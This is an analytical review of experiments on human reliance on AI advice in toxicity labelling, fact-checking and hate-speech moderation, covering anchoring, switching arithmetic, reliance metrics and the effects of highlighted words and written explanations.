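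*When AI moderates online content* (2022) describes an experiment in which 676 people saw moderation decisions about posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They trusted an AI moderator as much as a human one, but their trust in the AI depended on which ideas about machines came to mind when they learned it had made the decision. The study did not test whether those ideas would also change people's own labels.

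Beck and colleagues found that the effort of disagreeing affects how often people disagree. They had no group that checked the tables without suggestions, so their results can't show how far the suggestions moved people from the answers they would have given alone. Their task also differs from toxicity labeling, because a careful reader can look up the correct emissions figure, but a comment doesn't contain its consensus toxicity.

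### When following the prediction is reasonable

Participants in the toxicity experiment were guessing readers' ratings. They had help from a classifier trained on such ratings and only a vague warning about its quality, so a sensible participant should sometimes have changed her answer.

How often an annotator should switch to the model's answer depends on how accurate she thinks the model is. Suppose she is torn between "a minority" and "a majority", and the model predicts "a majority". She assumes that the model is right 60% of the time and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three answers. It would then predict "a majority" 60% of the time when that is correct, and about 13% of the time when the correct answer is "a minority". The prediction is 4.5 times as likely if "a majority" is correct, so she should choose that answer unless she was more than 82% sure of "a minority"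 before seeing the prediction.

The model was in fact right on 37.5% of the comments. With that figure, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.8, and she should switch unless she was more than 64% sure of her own answer. Even someone who knew how poor the model was would have had reason to follow it when she was less sure than that. Someone who overrated it would also have followed it when she was, say, 75% sure, and switching on those comments would have made her labels less accurate. These losses could cancel out the gains on comments she was less sure about, leaving higher agreement and no improvement in accuracy, as in the experiment, even if everyone reasoned well from what they knew. The calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. She may well mislabel the same comments as the model, which would make its prediction less useful.

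In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), Collins criticizes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, then lowered its accuracy to 58% in the test. Workers who followed the model did worse when it was wrong, and the researchers took this as a sign of anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the model. He argues that anyone who uses advice will do worse when it is wrong, and that the workers with AI help also did much better than unaided people when the model was right. He thinks people give AI advice too little weight more often than too much, because the AI is usually the better forecaster.

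This argument rules out calling the whole ten-point rise in agreement a bias, but it doesn't show that the whole rise was reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved towards a number from a wheel, and Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong figures when objecting meant more typing, although the amount of typing has no bearing on whether a figure is right. The extra deference that Lai and Tan saw when they called a model 50% accurate fits better with the view that people were deferring reasonably. It vanished when they put the figure in plainer words, so many people had probably misunderstood the percentage.

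The case for deferring to the prediction is also much weaker when people are reporting their own reactions or applying a site's rules than when they are guessing how other readers would react.

### What the toxicity evidence can separate

The toxicity experiment's clearest evidence is on whether people follow the prediction to save effort. If they do, they should answer faster, but people who saw the prediction were, if anything, slower. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI advice on medical symptoms, cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people took longer over decisions when a colleague often disagreed with the AI. Saving effort is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. It could still be part of it, because the average time would rise if a few people copied the prediction quickly while many others stopped to think.

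The experiment provides much less evidence about the other processes. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the prediction, so there is no initial value from which to calculate a weight of advice. Everyone who saw a prediction saw a genuine one from the same model, with the same vague warning. Under both anchoring and reasonable inference, answers would move towards the prediction, whether it is right or wrong. Collins raises the same problem with Rastogi and colleagues' results, where workers with 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong predictions more often than workers with 10. The extra time may have let them adjust further from an anchor or find a reason to overrule a model they trusted by default.

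Evidence from a hate speech dataset is weaker still. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) checked whether hints from a model had anchored its annotators by having the same people label 500 new items without hints. Agreement among the annotators was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. If the hints had pulled everyone strongly towards the model, the annotators would probably have agreed with each other more when they saw them, so the result counts a little against a large shift. But the paper does not report how often the labels matched the model's. The items were also different, and the annotators had already worked with the hints and could have learned to label as the model does.

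Adding two groups to Carton and colleagues' design would help distinguish anchoring from inference. One group could see a label that they knew a computer had picked at random, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw a number from a wheel. The label would contain no information about readers, so any movement towards it would have another cause. Another group could see the real predictions but report only whether they personally found each comment toxic. Other people's opinions say little about that, so participants who treat the prediction as evidence should mostly ignore it, while those who anchor on it should still move towards it.

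## Why people do not reject only the bad advice

Carton and colleagues concluded that when participants in the toxicity experiment rejected the classifier's advice, they were "as likely to discard good advice as to reject bad advice". Someone who could tell when the classifier was wrong would reject only its wrong predictions and label more accurately than either she or the classifier could alone, but the participants did not manage this.

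The claim that people do not reject only the bad advice could mean three things. It could mean that people rejected the same share of correct predictions as of wrong ones, which the experiment's averages contradict. It could mean that seeing the predictions raised agreement equally whether the model was right or wrong, which the averages neither confirm nor rule out. Or it could mean that people became no more accurate, which the averages support.

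### What blind switching does to accuracy

Suppose that people switch blindly. They sometimes replace their own answer with the model's, but they do so no more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Their new accuracy then depends on three numbers:

- *a* is how often they are right without help.
- *q* is how often the model is right.
- *s* is the switch rate, the share of their disagreements with the model in which they adopt its answer.

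The model can correct a person only where it is right and she is wrong. If both are right on a share *c* of the comments, that leaves *q* − *c*, and switching there gains *s*(*q* − *c*). The model can mislead her only where she is right and it is wrong, which is a share *a* − *c*, and switching there costs *s*(*a* − *c*). Where both are wrong, switching doesn't affect accuracy. When we subtract the loss from the gain, *c* cancels out:

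new accuracy = *a* + *s*(*q* − *a*)

Blind switching therefore moves people's accuracy part of the way towards the model's, up or down.

In the toxicity experiment, *a* was 54.4%, *q* was 37.5% and *s* was about 18%, so blind switching would have lowered accuracy to 51.3%. Actual accuracy was 52.5%, a difference of about half a comment in 48, which is well within the margin of error.

People who saw the model's full highlighting did somewhat better by this standard. Blind switching would have lowered their accuracy from 51.4% to 49.0%, but those who also saw predictions scored 52.4%. Averaged over both comparisons, people beat blind switching by about 2.3 points, which is close to the margin of error. They may have adopted correct predictions slightly more readily than wrong ones, but the evidence is weak.

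If the model had been right 80% of the time, the same blind switching would have raised accuracy to 59.0%.

People came very close to blind switching in one experiment. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to label 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, showed them an AI's label for each, and let them change their answers. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. One group of 100 people saw the labels without explanations. They switched 30% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and 28% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, which is what the formula gives for a switch rate of 29%.

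### What the averages rule out

Carton and colleagues reported how often people agreed with the model and how often they were right. They did not calculate rejection rates from these averages, but the averages are enough to show that the rates were unequal. This is because anyone who agrees with a wrong prediction is also wrong, so accepting many wrong predictions limits how accurate people can be.

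People who saw predictions without highlighting accepted correct predictions at a higher rate than wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers they gave, the model was right 375 times and wrong 625 times. People agreed with it 535 times and were right themselves 525 times. If they had accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rate, they would have accepted about 200 correct ones and 335 wrong ones, and rejected the other 290 wrong ones. Even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong prediction, they would have been right only about 490 times, 35 fewer than they actually were.

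To make up the difference, people must have accepted more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. Accepting a correct prediction in place of a wrong one adds at most two right answers, so it takes at least 17 or 18 such swaps. People therefore rejected at most 42% of the correct predictions and at least 49% of the wrong ones. The two rates are probably further apart, because these limits assume that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then picked the right answer from the remaining three.

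This gap doesn't show that people used the predictions selectively. By the same calculation, the unassisted group's answers matched at least 47% of the correct predictions and at most 41% of the wrong ones, though this group saw no predictions. A correct answer always matches a correct prediction and never matches a wrong one, so anyone who knows something about the task will seem to accept good advice more often than bad, even if they never look at it.

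Selectivity is how much more seeing a prediction increases agreement when the prediction is correct than when it is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing how often people agree with the classifier without seeing its predictions. Agreement rose by 10.3 points overall, and the increase could have been the same for correct and wrong predictions. That would fit the averages if about nine in ten switches to a wrong prediction replaced a right answer. This share is high given that people had four answers to choose from, but the change in accuracy is too uncertain to rule it out.

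If agreement rose by 10.3 points for both correct and wrong predictions, people would still have been slightly more ready to switch to the correct ones. Unassisted people already matched more of the correct predictions, which left fewer answers to change, so the same rise would mean a switch rate of at least 19% for correct predictions and at most 18% for wrong ones.

The lack of improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about people's judgement because the model was so poor. Unassisted people and the model were both right on at least 17.6% of the comments. If the figure was exactly 17.6%, the model could correct people on 19.9% of the comments and mislead them on 36.8%. To stay as accurate as they were without the model, people would then have had to switch to its answer 1.85 times as readily when it was right as when it was wrong. If both were right more often, the ratio would have had to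 be higher. People could therefore have had a real but modest ability to spot the model's errors and still lost accuracy.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often use "appropriate reliance" to mean following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes this definition as common but not settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the experiments measured only whether people's final answers followed correct or wrong advice. Another ten also considered people's answers before they saw the advice. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

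The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, someone labels 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, sees a prediction for each, and then gives a final label.

| First label | Prediction | Comments | Keeps first label | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 |

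The labeler starts with 60 of 100 labels right and ends with 64, while the model is right about 70. Her first labels match 64% of the model's correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. Her final labels match 79% of the correct predictions (55 of 70) and 70% of the wrong ones (21 of 30). Her higher final agreement with correct predictions doesn't show that she followed the model selectively, because she already agreed with them more often before seeing its advice.

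Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the comments on which the first label and the prediction differ. Their "relative AI reliance" is the share of her wrong first labels that she corrects when the model is right, here 10 of 25, or 40%. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of her right first labels that she keeps when the model is wrong, here 9 of 15, or 60%. She therefore switches blindly, on 40% of these comments whether the model is right or wrong. The formula gives the correct final accuracy of 64%.

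In the hotel review experiment, people without explanations seem to have mostly stuck with their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice, but they also rejected 70% of the correct advice that contradicted them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also start from the disagreements, but they separate how often someone follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. In the example, she follows the model in 16 of 40 disagreements. If she always knew whether she or the model was right, she would follow it in 25 and get 85 labels right. If she followed it only 16 times, but always when it was right, she would get 76. She actually gets 64, so she loses nine correct labels by following the model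 too rarely ("reliance loss") and twelve by following it on the wrong comments ("discrimination loss"). Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the most that combining her judgment with the model's could add. Here that is 15 labels, the difference between 85 and the 70 the model gets alone.

These losses depend on what an ideal decision-maker could know. If nothing distinguishes the comments the model gets right from those it gets wrong, the best anyone can do is follow it every time and get 70 right. The twelve labels of discrimination loss would then be due to missing information, and more care would not recover them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that treating every case as unique exaggerates what an ideal person could achieve, so they repeated their analyses with similar cases grouped together.

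By their measure, the person in the example relies on the model too little, because she follows it in 40% of disagreements instead of 62.5%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) would count her as relying on it too much, because it compares how often her final labels match the model's across all comments (76%) with how often the model is right (70%). The arithmetic is correct in both measures, but the second includes the 60 comments on which she and the model agreed from the start, 15 of which they both got wrong.

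Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate, as a benchmark, the accuracy of someone who matches the model 76% of the time but can't tell when it is right. She would be right on 76% of the comments the model gets right and 24% of those it gets wrong, or about 60% overall. The person in the example gets 64%, but she switched blindly, so the difference comes entirely from her own knowledge and doesn't show that she can tell when the model is right. If she had ignored every prediction, she would also have beaten the benchmark, scoring 60% against 54%. The benchmark is still useful for experiments like the toxicity one, in which people see the prediction at once and researchers have no first answer to compare, though it assumes two possible labels instead of four.

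A score that combines how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice can also improve when they get no better at telling the two apart. If most advice is right, following more of it is enough to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on a different task in which adding explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

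### What selective rejection requires

Guo and colleagues applied their method to the law school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people and the model were about equally accurate. People followed the model too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling such people to trust the model less would barely help, because they would reject good advice along with bad.

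To choose better which advice to follow, people need some sign of when the model is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If all of a model's errors are random, people do best by always following either their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more accurate. In the toxicity experiment, people were more accurate than the model, so this policy would have meant ignoring it.

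People can reject some of a classifier's bad advice if they notice a pattern in its errors. Suppose a moderator and a classifier disagree on 100 comments, and each is right on 50. In 20 of these comments, someone is swearing in a friendly way, and the classifier is wrong on 18 of them. A moderator who has noticed this can overrule the classifier on those 20 and follow it on the other 80. She then gets 18 and 48 right, for a total of 66 instead of 50.

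To reject only the classifier's wrong predictions, an annotator needs evidence about the classifier that she hasn't already used to form her own opinion of the comment. If the classifier labels friendly swearing as toxic and she also reads it as hostile, she will agree with those predictions and never think to overrule them. If she rejects predictions only because they differ from her opinion, she will keep all her own answers, including the wrong ones.

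In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make a similar idea precise by measuring how much a piece of information could improve decisions beyond what people's judgement already captures. The decision-maker may also have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor can examine a patient, while the model has only the records. A moderator who can read the surrounding conversation might have the same advantage over a classifier that is given one comment at a time.

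The participants in the toxicity experiment had few such cues, since they saw neither the surrounding conversation nor the model's confidence. Carton and colleagues suggest that participants had more trouble predicting how the public would perceive certain words than finding those words. If so, the uncertainty that made people's own answers unreliable also kept them from checking the model's. For example, someone who doesn't know how most readers will take "Just wondering" can't tell whether the model has misjudged their reaction.

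All annotators can use their own confidence as one cue to whether the model's advice is good. Following the model when they are unsure and overruling it when they are sure would work well if they are right more often when they feel sure. If they are overconfident, they will reject good advice on comments they only think they understand.

### Overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how well people use advice when they know how confident the AI is. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to each judge whether 30 statements about facts from Wikipedia were true or false. Next to each statement was GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o was a leading language model at the time, and it made these estimates without internet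 access.

These conditions were much more favourable than those in the toxicity experiment. The researchers calibrated the probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true, and explained this to the participants. Participants could search the web, and they saw the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20.

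Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it, so they overruled the AI too often on the statements where it was most reliable.

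They could have done so because they trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues used a second experiment from September 2024, in which 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The answers people gave without the AI showed how useful their own information was. The researchers could then compare the way people combined their own information and the AI's to the way an ideal statistician would.

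In a simplified version of this analysis, each source should get a weight of 1 if the two are independent. People gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8, slightly too low, and their own information a weight of 1.6, far too high. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. Correcting everything would add 2.2 points. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

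The estimates assume that everyone combines information in the same way, and the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance. Professionals may behave differently. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated a weight of 0.87 for the doctors' own information and only 0.26 for the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. Nobody has shown which pattern fits content moderators.

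Better judgement would have helped people only a little. A statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities as well as possible was right 75.3% of the time, about two percentage points more often than people with the AI's help. By this estimate, at least 7.7% of people's errors came from combining the information badly. Many of the other errors were probably unavoidable given the information available from people and the AI.

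Seeing the AI's probabilities also made people work less. They were about 10% less likely to use outside sources and spent about 8% less time per statement. In the first experiment, they took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certain to be true than when it rated the chances as even. Working less only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information.

The second experiment tested five ways of dividing the work. In two of them, the AI labeled the statements it was confident about and people labeled the rest.

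| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for individual statements | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues had used the first experiment to predict all five results, and every prediction was within about two percentage points. Letting the AI decide only the clear cases was 2.6 points better than showing people its probability for every statement, and 1.6 points better than letting the AI decide everything. People therefore contributed something, but mainly on statements the AI could not classify with confidence. For those statements, seeing its probability made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.7%, well within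 chance). Showing people three rough categories worked as well as showing them exact probabilities.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With web search, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly on its own. This understates its ability, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, showing them the probabilities and letting them decide would lower accuracy to 83.0%. When the model is that much better than the people checking it, letting them reject its advice mostly adds errors. The best division of labour would leave 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%.

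The same overconfidence would have done less harm in the toxicity experiment, where people were more accurate than the model and could have kept their 54.4% accuracy by ignoring it. A website also could not safely copy the fact-checking policy by letting a toxicity classifier decide every comment with an extreme score, because Kumar and colleagues' participants often disagreed with even very high scores from Perspective. The site would first have to recalibrate the scores against its own readers' ratings, so that a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that a reader would find the comment toxic.

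## What highlighted words and written explanations change

Researchers have long hoped that showing people a classifier's reasons as well as its prediction would improve their selectivity by helping them catch more of its mistakes. If the screen had highlighted "shit" as the reason for Perspective's high score on "holy shit, you are perfect!", a moderator could have seen that the classifier had missed the compliment.

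In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined the mistakes of a classifier trained on comments from news sites. In their examples, the classifier tended to rely on a single loaded word in false alarms and on several words in correct detections. A moderator who knew this could learn to distrust a highlight on one isolated word. But Dhara and Sheth studied only the classifier, not people using the highlights to make decisions. Carton and colleagues tested highlights on people in their toxicity experiment, where four groups saw some words in red.

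### How the model chose its words

The full highlighting marked every word the model had selected to make its prediction. Training pushed the model to select everything offensive, but also penalized each selected word and each break between selected passages, which favoured a few short phrases. Carton and colleagues wanted complete highlights because minimal ones can mislead. If a comment contains three insults and the model marks only the worst, the commenter may conclude that the other two were acceptable.

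In the partial version, the researchers kept only the single passage from each comment from which the model could best predict the score. The keyword version came from a much simpler model that gives each word a fixed weight. It marked words such as "morons" regardless of context. Because this model was separate from the one making the predictions, its highlights could contradict the prediction beside them.

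All three versions highlighted a word fully or not at all. None highlighted words that made a comment seem harmless, so "you are perfect" could never appear as a reason to leave a comment up.

### Faster answers, no fewer mistakes

| Prediction | Highlighting | Accuracy | Agreement | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
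| Hidden | Full | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Visible | None | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Visible | Full | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Visible | Partial | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Visible | Keyword | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

When people could see the prediction, adding full highlighting changed neither their accuracy nor their agreement with the model. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a change in accuracy of up to three or four points, but the estimated effects are almost exactly zero.

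Highlighting cut the time people spent on each comment from 11.87 seconds to 9.95, saving about a minute and a half over 48 comments. This brought them back to the speed of people who saw no prediction. Carton and colleagues suggest that the highlights helped people decide more quickly whether to believe the model. People may also have read the red words and skimmed the rest. The researchers advise that a site with time to spare might do better without highlights, because people then have to work through their disagreements with the classifier.

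The three versions gave similar results, so a list of rude words did about as well as a neural network. But this was a weak test of the differences between them, because the three groups often saw nearly the same screen. The model predicted that about half of the comments were not toxic, and every version marked few or no words in those comments.

Highlighting may have failed to improve accuracy because people could already find words such as "morons" without help, and the highlights did not show how many readers would object.

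### When nothing is highlighted

Highlighting changed the kind of mistakes people made, most clearly when they saw no prediction. Guesses that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3% of all answers, and guesses that were too high fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the three-point fall in accuracy was not. Answering "a majority" when the truth was "a large majority" also counted as guessing too low, so the 35.3% is not the share of toxic comments that people missed.

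People seem to have taken the absence of red words as a sign that a comment was harmless. The instructions described the highlights as the algorithm's attempt to mark toxic content, so people could reasonably infer that the model had given a comment without highlights a low score, even if they weren't shown its prediction. The model did score all such comments low. But a low score was an unreliable sign that a comment was harmless, because the model rated comments too low more often than too high.

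For example, the comment "Did you read the article before you rewrote it? Just wondering." contains no rude word, so the model might highlight nothing. After seeing no highlights, a participant who would have guessed that a minority of readers objected might choose "a small minority" instead.

People can also check a highlight more easily than its absence. A reader can look at a marked word such as "shit" and disagree with the model, but when nothing is marked, she has to read the whole comment to find out what the model missed. Carton and colleagues saw signs of this when they split the comments by prediction. Highlighting made people agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it was not. They did not include this split in their significance tests, but the pattern fits the rise in low guesses.

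The highlights may also have drawn people's attention away from the unmarked words, some of which were toxic. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from people inferring that an unmarked comment is harmless, and both could have happened.

Skipping words may benefit people who read abuse all day. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 283 people reviewed 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. They rated six unpleasant feelings, such as sadness and anger, before and after. On a scale from 6 to 30, discomfort rose by 1.7 points among people who saw highlighted words and by 3.4 among those who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that people could look at a few highlighted words without taking in the whole insult. If so, the skipping that reduced their distress could also make them miss context.

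### Spelling out what a comment implies

Many prejudiced posts contain no offensive word to highlight. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tried written explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. For a harmless post that looks toxic, the explanation gives the reason it is acceptable, for example that the writer swears without showing prejudice.

Researchers asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The researchers chose the 20 harder posts from ones that a classifier got wrong, keeping those that at least two researchers thought had a clear answer. Participants could allow a post, allow it as merely aggressive, put a warning on it, or block it. One group saw no explanation, one saw only the name of the targeted group, one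 saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, and one saw explanations written by the researchers.

Unlike highlighting, written explanations made people somewhat more accurate and slowed them down. The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless ones that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts. People with either kind of explanation took about 15 seconds per post instead of 10.6.

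The quality of the explanations accounts for much of the gap. GPT-3.5 was right about only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. It wrongly explained one post as harmless, and 39.8% of participants who saw that explanation answered correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. It was right about another post, which implied a stereotype about transgender people, and the share of correct answers rose by about 20 percentage points.

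Zhang and colleagues also report how often people were right when the four answers are reduced to toxic or not toxic. On the subtly toxic posts, people were right 64.1% of the time with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. This 7.7-point gap is wider than the 4.8-point gap between the two headline gains, so the headline gains probably use a stricter score, and subtracting one set of figures from the other would be misleading.

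In the two-way figures, participants scored lower than they would have by simply following the explanations. The researchers' explanations were always right, so following them would have given a score of 100% overall, but participants scored 80.4%. Following GPT-3.5's explanations would have given 83.3%, but participants scored 77.4%.

The gain from the researchers' explanations is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because these explanations contained no errors. The same researchers had decided the correct answers, so their explanations showed participants how they had judged each post. Participants may have improved because they thought harder about the stereotypes, as more than three quarters of them reported, or because they worked out the desired answer from the explanations.

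### Explanations that give away the label

A written explanation usually reveals the prediction even when the screen doesn't show it. Someone who reads "This post implies that women are weak" can tell that the classifier must have predicted "toxic". In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 first classified each post as offensive or not, then wrote an explanation to fit that classification, which participants didn't see. Experiments like this therefore compare people who can infer a prediction with people who can't, so some of the effect may come from the prediction alone.

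Some participants saw only the name of the group a post targeted, or "N/A". A name implied that the post was toxic, and "N/A" implied that it was not, so these people had something close to a bare prediction. They were no more accurate than people without help, which is some evidence that the small gain from GPT-3.5's full sentences came from more than the label those sentences revealed.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) looked directly at whether explanations give away a model's label, though in a task unrelated to toxicity. Eleven volunteers decided whether 200 Instagram posts were paid advertising. Some saw key words and a short explanation from GPT-3.5, but not its label. One explanation pointed out that a post had a discount code and a link to a platform for paid partnerships, which leaves little doubt that GPT-3.5 had labelled it as advertising.

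Four people labelled the posts both with and without the explanations. Their majority label matched GPT-3.5's hidden label on 78.5% of the posts without explanations and 87.0% with them, a net change of 17 posts. The share they called sponsored barely changed, from 53.1% to 54.5%, so they had moved towards the model's labels in both directions, switching some posts to sponsored and others to not sponsored.

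Volunteers who saw explanations also agreed more with each other, which the researchers present as better labelling, although Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish accuracy. People who follow the same advice will agree more whether it is right or wrong. With four people, the size of the shift is very uncertain, and labelling the same posts twice could have changed their answers.

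Highlighting revealed less about the model's prediction in the toxicity experiment. People who saw only the words highlighted in red matched the prediction hardly more often than people who saw neither the highlighting nor the prediction. Red words can suggest that a comment is toxic, but not which of four bands the model chose. For example, someone who changed their answer from "a majority" to "a minority" because no words were highlighted would still not match a prediction of "a small minority".

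### Arguing for a chosen answer

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how much the wording of an explanation persuades people, apart from whether it is right. For each of 100 tweets, they told GPT-3 to write one explanation of why the tweet was hateful and another of why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5, with different people for each kind of explanation.

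One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me". GPT-3 generated one explanation of why the tweet was hateful, which was that it played down Nazi ideology, and another of why it was harmless, which was that it merely proposed banning Nazis. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three who saw the first explanation rated it 4, 1 and 4, and three who saw the second rated it 2, 1 and 1.

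The averages show the same effect. The table gives the results for GPT-3's short explanations, split by whether most of the original annotators had called the tweet hateful.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

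When people saw a single argument, their ratings moved towards its conclusion in three of the four cases. The exception was the argument that a hateful tweet was hateful, which people already thought. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its argument that a harmless tweet was hateful had little effect, perhaps because the longer argument made the flaws in its reasoning easier to see.

GPT-3 wrote an argument for whichever side the researchers chose, so the existence of an argument was not evidence about the tweet. The argument's content could still have been evidence, since it might have helped readers notice a meaning they had missed. Readers did not know that the model would also have written an argument for the opposite side.

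Wang and colleagues also warn that explanations made people misclassify about 20% of tweets. This figure probably overstates the harm. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. If each person had an 80% chance of calling a tweet hateful, two panels of three would disagree by chance 19% of the time, even without explanations. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

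Showing both arguments nearly cancelled the shift but gave people more to read. The two step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words together, and 69 of 300 people never scrolled far enough to read them fully. Keeping the average rating unchanged with a balanced explanation also doesn't in itself improve anyone's accuracy.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, but their task differs from toxicity labelling because it has a legal answer. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. One group had no AI help. A second saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. Each person in the two groups with AI help got correct advice once and advice favouring the wrong law once.

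| AI advice | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the right law | 86.7% correct | 82.0% correct |
| Favoured the wrong law | 46.0% correct | 74.0% correct |

On these figures, the single suggestion does better overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The arguments protected people most when the wrong law closely matched the right one, which was also when a single suggestion misled them most. People took longer with the arguments. When the advice was correct, the median time was 236 seconds with them and 204 without.

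However, people may have done better with the arguments partly because nothing was preselected, whereas the single suggestion came already marked on the screen. Some of the less relevant laws also had only token arguments beside them. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the reasons people wrote in their reports were no better in either group than among people working alone.

### Professional moderators

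Experienced moderators know their platform's rules, so they might have less to learn from an explanation and be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. One block showed only the posts. Another added the text of the rule each post supposedly broke. The third marked phrases in each post and labelled their roles, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

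The labelled phrases saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, while the rule text saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. 60% said they had used the labelled phrases consistently. Moderators already know the rules, so only an explanation tied to the post was useful to them.

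Individual moderators varied a lot around the average. Nine of the 25 were significantly faster with labelled phrases, and three were slower. All three had started with the labelled-phrase block, so they may still have been getting used to the posts, which were unlike those they normally see.

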